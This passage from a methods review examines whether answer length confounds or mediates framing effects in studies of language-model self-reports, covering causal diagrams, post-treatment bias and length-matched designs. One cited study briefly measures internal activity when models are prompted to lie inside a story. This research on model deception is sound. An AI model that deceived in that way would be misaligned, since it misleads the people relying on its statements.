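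The language results again show that a count and a rate can give different results. The share of words expressing insight did not vary with reflection. But more reflective people wrote more, so they presumably used more such words in total, and a researcher who counted them would have found an association with reflection that is absent from the rate. The share of words such as "should" and "would" fell as reflection increased.

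All the participants responded to the same instructions, so differences in length came from the people. In a framing experiment the prompts differ, and a prompt can lengthen the answer for any of the reasons in the previous section. A long answer from a person is also some evidence of interest, because writing takes people time and effort in a way it doesn't for a model.

*The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (Kroczek, May and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a framing study because it varied what people were responding to. In virtual reality, 46 volunteers talked with a character controlled by a language model, which had instructions to be either extraverted or introverted. People spoke more words per topic with the extravert and liked it more, but they did not feel significantly closer to it or report a stronger sense of its presence. With so few people,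 the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in closeness. The extravert was also instructed to ask follow-up questions, which would lead almost anyone to say more.

Kroczek and colleagues counted words per topic because participants read out prepared questions, and those who talked to the terse introvert got through more of them. A total word count would have overstated these participants' engagement by including the extra questions they read aloud.

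Word count is a fair measure of engagement in a model's self-report only if the framing lengthens answers about the model more than it lengthens answers to unrelated questions, such as the one about bicycle pumps, and if another measure also shows more engagement. Even then, the extra words can be interpreted in two ways. In the study by Weatherhead and colleagues, people who wrote more were more likely to mention each of the seven kinds of check the researchers recorded, from phoning the restaurant to consulting a medical regulator. Writing at greater length may have led them to mention more checks, or they may have needed more words because they had more checks to describe.

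## Whether length is a confounder or part of the response

When one framing draws longer answers than another, controlling for length can remove a real effect or produce one that doesn't exist. Researchers can control for length by adding word count to a regression or by comparing only answers of similar length. Either method treats length as a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. But the length of the answer can't have influenced the framing, because the experimenter chooses the framing before the model writes anything.

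### The causal diagram

A causal diagram is a set of arrows from causes to effects. In a framing experiment, one arrow runs from the framing to answer length, and another from length to marker count. A third runs directly from the framing to marker count and stands for any effect on content that doesn't depend on length.

Answers to the same prompt also vary, so the diagram needs an unseen disposition with arrows to both length and marker count. If the study uses one model, the disposition may just be the first few words sampled. An answer that opens with "There is something like curiosity here" will probably run longer and contain more markers than one that opens with "As an AI". The disposition also includes lasting differences between models if the study uses several.

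No other variable influences the framing, because the experimenter assigns it at random or sends every question under every framing. Length lies on a causal path from the framing to the marker count, so it is a mediator rather than a confounder. A confounder could appear if a researcher collected existing conversations and compared emotional prompts with dry ones, because the user's topic might influence both the prompt and the answer.

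The total effect is the whole difference that the framing makes, including what it does by changing length:

total effect = average markers under the realistic framing − average markers under the neutral framing

The effect without adjustment for length is the number to use when someone will read or score the answers as the model writes them. For example, a company that interviews a model before retiring it may need to know whether a warmer opening would lead the model to make more statements of feeling, whatever the reason.

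The effect at fixed length, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect, is the difference between framings that would remain if the experimenter could set every answer to the same length, say 150 words. It shows whether the framing changes what the model says in a given amount of space, so a claim about a genuine response effect depends on it. Its size can vary with the length chosen, since 20-word answers may have room only for a denial under either framing, while 200-word answers could differ a lot.

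In the invented complaints study, the total effect is 4 − 2 = 2 markers. If the extra 100 words contained markers at the usual rate, the effect at fixed length is 0. Both numbers are correct. The total effect alone doesn't show that the model's language became more emotional, but readers may still see a difference even if the fixed-length effect is 0.

Estimating the total effect only requires comparing the average outcomes under the two framings. Estimating the effect at fixed length is much harder, because the model determines how long each answer is, and answers of equal length under the two framings may differ in other ways.

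### A regression that invents an effect

Let F be 0 for the neutral framing and 1 for the realistic one. Let U be the unseen disposition, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often under both framings. Suppose that length L and marker count M are

L = 100 + 100F + 50U

M = 2 + 2U

The realistic framing adds 100 words. Neither framing (F) nor length (L) appears in the equation for M, so the total effect of framing on M and its effect at fixed length are both zero.

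| Disposition U | Length, neutral | Length, realistic | Markers under either framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 1 | 150 | 250 | 4 |

Now suppose a researcher who can't see U regresses M on F and L, which means finding the formula that best predicts the marker count from framing and length. The equation for length gives U = (L − 100 − 100F) / 50. Substituting this into the equation for markers gives

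M = 2 + 2(L − 100 − 100F) / 50 = −2 + 0.04L − 4F

The formula fits every answer perfectly, but it implies that the realistic framing removes four markers, although the framing has no effect on markers.

The two answers of 150 words show where the −4 comes from. Under the neutral framing, 150 words is long, so that answer has U = 1 and contains four markers. Under the realistic framing, 150 words is short, so that answer has U = −1 and contains none. Comparing answers of equal length therefore compares the most forthcoming neutral answers with the most reticent realistic ones. Random assignment had balanced the disposition across the framings, but adjusting for length unbalanced it. Length is a collider, a variable with arrows pointing to it from two others (here F and U), and holding a collider constant creates an association between its causes.

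Excluding answers can distort the comparison in the same way. If the researcher drops answers under 100 words as too short to analyse, the neutral average rises from 2 markers to 3 while the realistic average stays at 2, so the realistic framing seems to remove one marker. Excluding refusals or one-line denials carries the same risk whenever the framing changes how many there are.

By contrast, the marker rate, which is total markers divided by total words, falls from 2 per 100 words under the neutral framing to 1 under the realistic one. This fall is a real effect of the framing, because the rate is an outcome in its own right and the comparison includes every answer. The rate fell because the framing added words, so it would be wrong to say that the framing suppressed the markers.

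With two framings and one measure of length, the regression always computes

adjusted effect = difference in markers − slope × difference in length

where the slope is the number of extra markers per extra word among answers to the same framing. In the example this is 0 − 0.04 × 100 = −4. The adjusted effect equals the effect at fixed length only if the slope measures what an extra word would itself contribute. In the example an extra word contributes nothing, and the slope of 0.04 comes entirely from the disposition.

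In the complaints study, the framings differ by 2 markers and 100 words. If each additional word within a framing goes with 0.02 more markers, the effect adjusted for length is zero. If forthcoming answers are both longer and richer in markers, the slope might be 0.04 markers per word, and the adjusted effect would be −2. The realistic framing could affect answers in the same way in both cases.

### Post-treatment bias

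Answer length is a post-treatment variable, meaning that it is measured after the framing is applied and the framing may have changed it. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls explicit adjustment for such variables "almost always a bad idea". One of its examples is a study of education and wages that includes only people with jobs, although education affects who has a job. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing groups at equal values of a post-treatment variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. For instance, if a drug saves weak patients who would otherwise have died, comparing only survivors makes the drug look worse than it is.

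The distortion can be large in real data. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. For a randomly chosen half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants leaned Democratic, and the added sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

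Montgomery and colleagues then repeated the analysis while controlling for how far each participant thought Eid was from their own politics, which they had asked after the biography. The estimate shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. It was +0.257 among participants who placed themselves within one point of her on a seven-point scale and −0.460 among the rest. The added sentence had made Eid seem more conservative. The people who felt close to her after reading it were therefore more conservative than those who felt close to her without it, so the subgroup comparison was largely between different kinds of people.

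This mistake is common among experimental researchers. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 46.7% controlled for a post-treatment variable, dropped cases based on one, or did both. The bias can have either direction and any size, so a researcher can't defend a length adjustment by calling it conservative.

Only part of the change produced by adjusting for length is bias. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) shows that in linear models the gap between the adjusted and total effects has two parts, one from blocking the path through the mediator and one from unintended bias. In the version of the complaints study with a slope of 0.04, the total effect is 2 and the adjusted effect is −2, so the gap is −4. The regression output gives only this total, not the two parts. If an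 extra word contributes 0.02 markers, blocking the path through length accounts for −2 of the gap, which is the change a researcher interested in the effect at fixed length wants. The other −2 is bias from the disposition.

The same problem has appeared with language models. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that adding log length to a regression flipped the sign of an estimated training effect. To address this, the study compared answers by assigned length.

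Researchers can also adjust for a variable that they measure before the treatment. With people, asking the question early may prime respondents to react differently to the treatment, a problem that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) analyse formally in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the variable in a separate conversation. In a study of several models, they could measure how much each model usually writes about unrelated subjects and safely adjust for that. This would account for lasting differences between models, but not for chance variation in length between answers from the same model.

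### A case for leaving length in

Some researchers don't adjust for length because they regard it as part of the behaviour under study. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar leaves word counts unadjusted, arguing that length is "downstream of the introspective process, not a confound". On this view, a model that examines itself more deeply writes more text and more introspective words, so adjusting for length would remove some of the introspection being measured.

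Under the protocol, a model is prompted to write 1,000 numbered "pulls" in a single reply. In each pull, it is supposed to examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", without answering it. The model may invent vocabulary for what it finds, and at the end it may choose one final word or say nothing. Replies range from about 3,000 to 30,000 tokens. The prompt contains none of the words that Dadfar later counts.

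For the main result, Dadfar recorded Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity at every token over 50 runs. Runs with more "loop" words, such as "recursive", "circular" and "cyclical", had higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44), meaning that the overall strength of the activity at one token better predicted its strength at the next. Dadfar interprets this as a self-report that tracks what the model is doing, since repetitive activity goes with talk of loops.

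The claim that length is downstream is reasonable for a framing experiment, where it means preferring to estimate the total effect. But this correlation is between two measurements of the same run, and the framing doesn't vary. If longer runs contain more "loop" words and also have higher autocorrelation, the two will be correlated even if nothing else connects them. For this question, length would then be a confounder in the ordinary sense, even if deep self-examination made the runs long.

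Length is also a doubtful measure of depth here. A 3,000-token reply has room for only three tokens per pull, so the shortest runs must have skipped or combined many steps. Length therefore partly reflects how fully the model followed the format.

Oddly, Dadfar does divide by length when comparing framings. Telling the model it was mere pattern-matching lowered its use of introspective words from 13.84 to 10.50 per 1,000 characters. In the steered version of this experiment, Dadfar also excluded nine runs that had fallen into repetitive loops of more than 10,000 characters. This exclusion selects on a post-treatment variable, but it barely changed the reported steering effect (d = 0.62 without those runs and 0.65 with them).

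#### The checks for length

Dadfar tested whether length alone produced the correlations. If it did, common words should correlate with internal activity too. The test applied the same analysis to ten control words, including "the" and "and", and five measures of activity. Of the 50 correlations, 16 were nominally significant, when chance would produce two or three. They clustered on spectral power, which measures slow rises and falls in the strength of the activity and accumulates as a run gets longer. "The" correlated with it at r = 0.65, more strongly than any introspective word did.

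Dadfar corrected for length by dividing spectral power by the number of tokens. In a second model, Qwen 2.5-32B, this cut the correlation between "resonance" words and one band of spectral power from 0.45 to −0.04. Length had accounted for the whole correlation, and Dadfar reports it as a null result. Two other correlations barely changed, going from 0.62 to 0.60 for "mirror" words and from 0.58 to 0.59 for "expand" words. No control word's correlation in Qwen stayed above 0.13. Because counts of common words rise with length, these results are good evidence that length doesn't explain the "mirror" and "expand" correlations.

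The "loop" result is less secure. The word "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at r = 0.40, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 0.44 for "loop" with only 50 runs. Dadfar sets "pull" aside because it tracks the output's dynamics by design, but that makes it a useful control. A partial correlation would help, since it measures how two variables are related after removing what a third predicts about each. If "loop" and "pull" counts correlated at 0.8 across runs, controlling for "pull" would reduce 0.44 to about 0.22, which would not be significant. If they correlated at 0.5, the result would be about 0.30 and would remain significant. Dadfar gives a partial correlation controlling for text length for another word family, "surge", but not for "loop".

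Dadfar relies instead on a descriptive control. The model wrote 25 texts about things that loop, such as roller coasters, knitting and motorway interchanges. These texts were longer than the self-examinations and contained far more "loop" words (39 per text against 4.4), but the correlation between "loop" words and autocorrelation was only 0.05. Dadfar argues that if length were responsible, the correlation should have appeared here too.

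That doesn't follow, because a correlation depends on variation, which a high average doesn't guarantee. If the descriptive texts were all long, their lengths may have varied too little to produce a correlation. The number of "loop" words in them also presumably depended mostly on the topic. With only 25 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, and a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives p ≈ 0.10. The contrast is much clearer for Qwen's "mirror" words, where the correlation is 0.62 in self-examination and −0.09 in descriptions of lakes and polished metal.

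The checks therefore reveal one artefact of length and make length an unlikely explanation for the "mirror" and "expand" results, but they don't settle whether it explains the "loop" result. They also don't show that "mirror" and "expand" describe the model's processing. Qwen used 71 "mirror" words per self-examination, and a repetitive reply might produce both a high count and a slow rhythm in the activity.

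### Matched pairs and length as a covariate

Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (August 2026) applied both common adjustments to a comparison similar to one between framings. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, they had language models write short case histories of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. These aren't self-reports, but the design is similar because a fuller prompt produces a somewhat longer text, which a judge model then checks for particular content.

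The zero-shot prompt gave only demographic details about the patient. The full prompt added statements from the patient's self-report and a graph showing which psychological components were present and how they influenced one another. The components came from a standard theory of the disorder and included a sense of current threat, negative appraisals and maladaptive strategies (such as avoiding reminders of the trauma). Responses averaged 753 words with the full prompt and 682 with the zero-shot prompt.

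Oren and colleagues held length roughly constant by pairing full and zero-shot vignettes about the same patient, with a median difference of 16 words. The effect on threat fell from 0.27 standard deviations to 0.03, but the effects on strategies (0.72) and appraisals (0.53) remained large.

They also ran a regression with the logarithm of word count as a covariate. The table shows how much the full prompt raised the proportion of vignettes in which the judge found each component.

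| Component | Without length | With length | Amount removed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maladaptive strategies | 0.429 | 0.396 | 0.033 | 92% |
| Negative appraisals | 0.332 | 0.311 | 0.021 | 94% |
| Trauma memory | 0.176 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 68% |
| Sense of threat | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 35% |

The regression reduced every component's effect by a similar amount, and memory's by slightly more than threat's. Threat stands out in the last column because its effect was small to begin with, so a reduction of that size removed most of it.

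Oren and colleagues argue that the loss is "mediation through the formulation" rather than confounding. Because the graph includes an instruction to portray threat, the model writes more about threat, and cutting the extra words would cut the threat content too. They are right that length can't confound the effect of a prompt that the experimenter assigned. The drop in the regression doesn't establish mediation, though, because an unseen disposition can produce the same drop. Their reasoning also means that no outcome of the test could count against the result, since they conclude that length was unimportant if an effect survives the adjustment and that length was part of the effect if it disappears.

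Other results from the same study make its account of threat less likely. A third prompt, which included the patient's statements but not the graph, produced vignettes averaging 750 words, almost the same as the full prompt, so the graph can't be what made the vignettes longer. When two clinical experts rated a smaller sample, they found threat in 86% of full vignettes and 19% of zero-shot ones. A 10% difference in length could hardly cause a gap that wide. The judge model may instead have been poor at recognising threat.

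The third prompt also provides better evidence on length than either adjustment. Its vignettes had nearly the same average length as the full prompt's, so comparing the two doesn't require selecting or adjusting by realised length. The judge found 75% of the causal links in the patient's graph when the model had seen the graph, and 34% when it had not.

Matching and regression both assume that nothing unmeasured influences both length and content among texts written from the same prompt. Regression also assumes that the chosen formula describes how content changes with length, usually with the same slope under every prompt. Both methods need enough overlap between the lengths of answers to different prompts. In this study the average lengths differ by only 71 words, so even a misleading slope can't shift the estimate much. In the complaints study the average length doubles, so matching would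 have to rely on unusually long neutral answers and unusually short realistic ones, and regression would have to extrapolate beyond most of the data.

Sorting answers into bins by word count is a coarser form of matching. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses it to compare models that write very different amounts. With no length limit, Grok 4 averaged 181 words and Kimi K3 averaged 441. A bin around 440 words would contain typical answers from Kimi and unusually long ones from Grok. The comparison is fair only if Grok's long answers differ from its typical ones in length alone.

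### Partial correlations across models

Adjusting for length is easier to justify when a study has no treatment. Contreras compared 25 models' questionnaire self-reports with ratings of their behaviour. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-reports correlated at r = .53 with judge models' ratings but only .18 with human ratings. This may be because judge models reward long, heavily formatted or enthusiastic answers, and models that write such answers also describe themselves as responsive.

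Contreras tested this by controlling for the average length, formatting density and exclamation mark rate of the rated answers. If those features were the common cause, the correlation between self-reports and judges should have fallen, but it rose to .67. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose to .30, which was still not significant, and agreement between humans and judges barely changed, from .59 to .58.

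A correlation can rise after adjustment when a control variable accounts for differences in one measure that are irrelevant to the other. Models that called themselves responsive tended to use fewer exclamation marks (r = −.41), while judges' ratings were almost unrelated to exclamation marks (r = .05). Controlling for exclamation marks alone would raise the correlation from .53 to about .60. With 25 models and three controls, the 95% interval around the adjusted correlation of .67 runs from roughly .35 to .85, so the rise may be due to chance. The more useful result is that the correlation stayed substantial after adjustment.

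The method assumes that the relationships are linear, that the three features capture the style that matters, and that length isn't itself a sign of responsiveness. If training makes a model more responsive and its answers longer, removing length also removes some responsiveness. That would normally weaken the correlation, but the correlation stayed strong, so this is a weak objection. Contreras concludes that judges and self-reports share something subtler than these features, perhaps a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

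### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known length adjustment in language model research comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. A model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Developers could raise this score by making their models write longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score corrected for length.

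*RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero. It estimates an effect at fixed length, namely how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

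This requires the regression to have the right form and, as before, no unseen cause of both length and quality. The second condition is hard to meet because a model may write more on the questions it knows most about. The term for the instruction can account for some questions being harder than others, but not for one model having an unusual amount to say. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability, which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which depends on length. In its experiments, length affected the judges' preferences by changing how much information an answer contained, so a correction for length can also penalise a model for being informative.

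AlpacaEval's developers could nevertheless check the corrected score against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.93 to 0.98. Better agreement with an independent measure is a reason to trust a correction even if its assumptions are doubtful. Researchers who adjust self-reports for length have no such measure, because nobody knows the correct rate of phrases like "I feel".

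## Holding length fixed by experimental design

A framing can change how much a model writes, so adjusting for length afterwards risks post-treatment bias. An experimenter can avoid that risk by setting the length in advance. Researchers use "length-matched baseline" for two ways of doing this, which solve different problems.

One way to hold length fixed is to match the prompts. In the invented complaints study, the experimenter would add text to the one-sentence neutral framing until it was as long as the realistic one. This tests whether prompt length alone changes the answer, but the model may still write 100 words under one framing and 200 under the other. Another way is to match the answers, for example by asking for 150 words under both framings. This addresses prompt-induced expansion, but the prompts can still differ in length and detail. The table lists common techniques for each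 approach.

| Technique | What it fixes | What it leaves free | What it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Prompt length | Answer length and relevant detail | Odd or repetitive text can affect the answer |
| Active control | Prompt length and amount of detail | Answer length | The control's own content can have an effect |
| Word target | The length requested | The length written | The request hints at how much there is to say |
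| Hard token cap | The maximum length | Any length below the cap | Endings disappear, and so can whole answers |
| Truncation after the fact | The amount of text scored | The length written | Only openings remain |
| Fixed-format answer | Answer length, almost completely | The effect of cues | The options limit the report, and some answers break the format |

### Padding the prompt

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) studied lying using residual rank, a measure of how much of a model's internal activity its eight strongest patterns fail to capture. Residual rank can rise with length, and prompts that told the model to lie as part of a story were longer than honest prompts. Nyoma therefore added repeated "Note:" tokens as filler at the start of the shorter prompts until the token counts matched.

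The padding raised the average for honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap with the lying prompts, which averaged 0.238. The lying prompt still scored higher for all 20 facts tested. Nyoma concludes that the remaining gap is due to deception. But a string of identical tokens probably adds less variety to a model's activity than a story of the same length, so this control may understate the effect of length. Padding with irrelevant ordinary prose would be a stricter test.

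In a longer conversation, the prompt also includes the model's own earlier answers. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how those answers affect the final one. The researchers gave five models tasks such as writing code, with the instructions spread over several turns. They then replayed the same user messages with every earlier answer replaced by "Acknowledged." and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

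The replacement removed the content of the earlier answers, but it also made the conversation much shorter. To separate the effects of content and length, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original. In 264 conversations run both ways, the single word raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched filler by 0.068. The shorter prompt therefore seems to explain little of the gain, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a length effect about half the size of the gain is still possible.

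The researchers matched conversations by word count, but token counts still differed substantially in the ones they checked. Replacing earlier answers with the single filler word also lowered coding scores by 0.133, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work.

A regenerated answer can also differ from the original by chance. Li and colleagues therefore took 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and regenerated the final answer with the history unedited as well. Both kinds of filler still improved the score by about 0.36 over this replay. (The gain is so large partly because they had selected conversations that went badly.)

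This method would suit the experiment by Berg and colleagues, in which each model wrote a passage about focus before answering a question about experience. Replacing that passage with neutral text of the same length would show whether the reports depend on the passage or only on the instruction.

### An active control that had the largest effect

An active control can test whether the amount of detail matters, which filler can't do because it gives a model nothing to discuss. In the complaints study, the control might name the company and quote three routine questions about opening hours, each as long as a complaint. If the complaints still drew more emotional answers, the number of details couldn't be the reason.

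*Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) shows how hard it is to find control content that has no effect of its own. An earlier study had asked models to reason in E-Prime, English without the verb "to be". It compared this only with a plain prompt and attributed the gains to removing that verb. The follow-up added a ban on 20 filler words, such as "very" and "just". Like E-Prime, this ban makes a model avoid certain words, but filler words play no part in logic, so Jehu-Appiah predicted little or no effect.

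Six models answered 130 reasoning questions, four times each, under five prompts. The word counts in the table are for the ethical dilemmas, one of the seven kinds of question.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Average words, ethical dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.0% | 486 |
| No "to be" | 86.7% | 352 |
| No "to have" | 88.0% | 368 |
| Advice on careful reasoning | 87.2% | 645 |
| No filler words | 89.0% | 409 |

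The filler-word ban, which was supposed to be inert, improved accuracy the most. Accuracy with E-Prime was 3.7 points higher than with the plain prompt but 2.3 points lower than with the ban. A self-report study therefore needs a plain baseline as well as an active control, so that readers can see whether the control is inert.

Jehu-Appiah now suggests that any constraint pushing a model away from its usual phrasing improves its reasoning. This explanation came after the results, and the benefit wasn't universal. Among answers that obeyed the filler-word ban, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.7%, slightly below its 84.0% with the plain prompt.

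Controlling the length of the prompt isn't enough to control the length of the answer. The prompts with bans were longer than the plain prompt, but they drew answers with fewer words on every kind of question. The prompt with advice on careful reasoning was also longer than the plain prompt, and it drew the longest answers.

### Asking for a number of words

To match answer lengths across conditions, an experimenter can include the same request in each one, such as "Answer in about 150 words". The actual lengths may still differ, because they depend on how well the model complies.

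Length errors are small when answers are very short. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models got the number right only 49.5% of the time, but they missed by an average of 0.7 words, which would hardly matter in a self-report study. Exact counts are a severe test, and in *IFHierBench* (2026), exact character and word counts were the two hardest kinds of instruction for the seven models tested.

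In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026), the three models missed targets of 300 or 600 words by an average of 7% to 12%. These errors remained even though the researchers inflated some requests to offset a tendency to write too little and regenerated answers that fell well outside the target.

Models miss length targets by more in long texts. In *StoryScope* (2026), where the target averaged 6,242 words, between 10% and 38% of each model's stories came within 10% of the target. GPT-5.4's stories were only 409 words too long on average, but individual stories missed the target by an average of 40% in either direction. Two conditions can therefore have similar average lengths even though individual answers vary widely. Models may miss targets partly because they estimate the length of their own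 output poorly. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small open models made less accurate estimates as their texts grew.

Upper limits seem easier for models to follow than exact lengths. In *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models, GPT-4o scored 97.0 out of 100 on "at most" requests and 49.1 on "equal to" requests. But an upper limit does little to equalise lengths, because a 20-word answer obeys a limit of 200 words. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, all eight models averaged below every limit, but under a 200-word limit Grok 4 averaged 107 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 190.

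A word limit can even lengthen answers. In the same study, every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much under a 1,000-word limit as with no limit, evidently because the number served as a hint about how long an answer should be.

A range may work better because it also sets a minimum. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) prompted models to write critiques of images in 50 to 150 words. The models kept 80% of the critiques within that range, and the rest were too long.

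Recent models still differ a lot in how well they keep to length limits. *MA-Bench* (2026) set a limit of 3,000 words for planning documents. At the medium effort setting, none of GPT-6 Astra's 50 documents exceeded the limit, but 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 did, as did all 30 from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Limits on the number of items give similarly mixed results. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, asked models to imitate people who had listed words beginning with F, and told the models how many words each person had produced. Of 45 model configurations, 33 were off by no more than 1.7 words on average, while Claude 4.6 Opus was off by 3.9. A self-report study that asks for five adjectives should therefore check that each response contains five.

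Length can still confound a comparison of two framings if the model writes answers of different lengths under the same length request. If both framings ask for 150 words and the model writes 145 under one and 165 under the other, the extra 20 words would add about 0.4 markers at a rate of 2 per 100 words. That could explain a difference of 0.4 markers between the framings, but not a difference of 2.

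A length request is also a cue, because asking for 400 words about a model's current state implies that there is a lot to report. Asking for a single word leaves no room to express doubt, which may be why Šekrst's request for one word without hedging drew more assertions of consciousness. If only one framing includes the length request, the request's effect can't be separated from the framing's.

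The length request must appear in every condition, with the same wording and in the same place, because wording affects how often models comply. In a comparison of nine models by Zhan and colleagues, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right count 54.9% of the time. The rate was 36.7% for a version with the number at the end of the sentence and 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

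Identical requests keep the cue constant but don't remove it, so the result applies to answers written under that request. Adding a condition with no request also lets the experimenter estimate the total effect.

### Assigned length in a study of financial warnings

The fullest example of this design is Hyojung Han's *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, from September 2026. Han trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to answer in Korean in a plainer, shorter style. On general prompts, the median answer shrank from nearly 1,500 characters to about 150. Han then checked whether the model still volunteered warnings when users asked about investments, for example that they could lose their principal or that deposit insurance didn't apply. The warnings came from a Korean industry body's model rules.

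Each answer was checked for the warnings that applied to it, using one strict and one loose set of text patterns. By the strict patterns, the original (base) model gave 27.6% of the applicable warnings and the style-trained model gave 6.1%. By the loose patterns, the base model gave 36.4% and the style-trained model gave 14.0%. The gap is about 22 percentage points in both cases.

The training might have made the model less inclined to warn people, or the warnings might have been missing only because the answers were short. Adjusting for realised length in a regression had reversed the sign of the gap, so Han assigned the answer length instead.

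The system prompt included a neutral instruction to answer in 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The base model, the style-trained model and a third version trained to include the warnings each answered the same 192 prompts at every length. The table shows each trained model's difference from the base model in percentage points, measured with the loose and strict patterns.

| Assigned length | Style-trained, loose | Style-trained, strict | Warning-trained, loose | Warning-trained, strict |
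|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 | +59.7 | +61.5 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 | +70.7 | +76.5 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 | +71.2 | +82.1 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 | +71.7 | +81.9 |

For the style-trained model, every interval includes zero at the two shorter lengths and excludes it at the two longer ones. Most of the original gap disappears when both models receive the same request, but 3 to 5 points remain at 400 and 800 characters.

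Han compared answers by their assigned length, regardless of their actual length. When asked for 800 characters, the base model wrote a median of 1,062 and the warning-trained model wrote a median of 620. Selecting answers by actual length would have reintroduced post-treatment bias, so Han kept every answer in its assigned group. Medical researchers do the same in intention-to-treat analysis, where they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned.

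This design holds the requested length fixed, but the actual lengths still differed. Shorter answers could account for the last few points of the style-trained model's gap. The difference in length strengthens the finding for the warning-trained model, which gave far more warnings while writing less.

Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the gap, but does not claim that the training caused the gap by shortening answers. Two features of the design support that caution. First, the original 22-point gap came from 48 prompts, while the gaps of 3 to 5 points at assigned lengths came from 192 prompts with no unrestricted condition, so the two results differ in prompts as well as in length control. Second, if the base model gives hardly any warnings in 100 characters, a style-trained model has little room to score lower, even if it is less likely to warn.

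A more basic doubt concerns which model wrote the answers. Han admits that the software for the disclosure runs recorded the model's name from its own settings and never asked the server which model was running. The base and style-trained models had used the same local connection at different times, and Han can no longer confirm which one answered. (The paper's closing statement says Han confirmed the models' identity in that part of the study, which seems to contradict the admission.)

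A mix-up of models could explain the gaps near zero, because two runs of the same model would also show no gap. The differences at 400 and 800 characters make a complete mix-up unlikely, and the warning-trained model's results are far too different to have come from the base model. But the tests at 100 and 200 characters need to be repeated with verified models.

The study is about warnings in financial advice rather than self-report, and it compares trained models rather than framings, so its results can't be used to estimate how much of a framing effect is due to length. Self-report researchers can still use its design by requesting several lengths under each framing, with the same wording each time, and keeping every answer in its assigned group. The outcomes are also similar, since a longer answer has more room for a warning or a marker.

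Matching answer lengths also would not correct for text patterns that work better on some answers than on others. The strict patterns confirmed 44% of the warnings that the loose patterns found in the style-trained model's answers, but 99% of those in the warning-trained model's. A marker list could similarly work better on the phrasing that one framing elicits than on the phrasing that another elicits.

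### Cutting answers short

A token cap stops the output after a certain number of tokens. Han set the cap high enough that no answer reached it. A low cap would have cut off warnings at the ends of sentences and so produced the effect under study.

A model can't shorten its answer to fit a cap that its prompt doesn't mention. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* combined its word range with a cap of 200 tokens. Three models often overran the range, and the cap cut off 21%, 38% and 92% of their critiques mid-sentence.

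Some models also use part of the allowance for hidden reasoning before writing a visible answer. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of language teaching, GPT-5 returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences under a cap of 1,500 tokens. It completed 19 with a cap of 4,096. If a realistic framing in a self-report study prompted more hidden reasoning, a low cap could make visible answers shorter or prevent them entirely, even if the same framing would have lengthened them without the cap.

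A cap of 2,048 tokens per answer may also have affected Jehu-Appiah's study of word bans. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, gained the most from the filler-word ban, with accuracy rising from 58.8% to 83.1%. But of its 520 planned answers per condition, the analysis includes only 182 with the plain prompt and 243 with the ban. If the cap caused many of the missing answers, part of the gain could come from differences in which answers were included.

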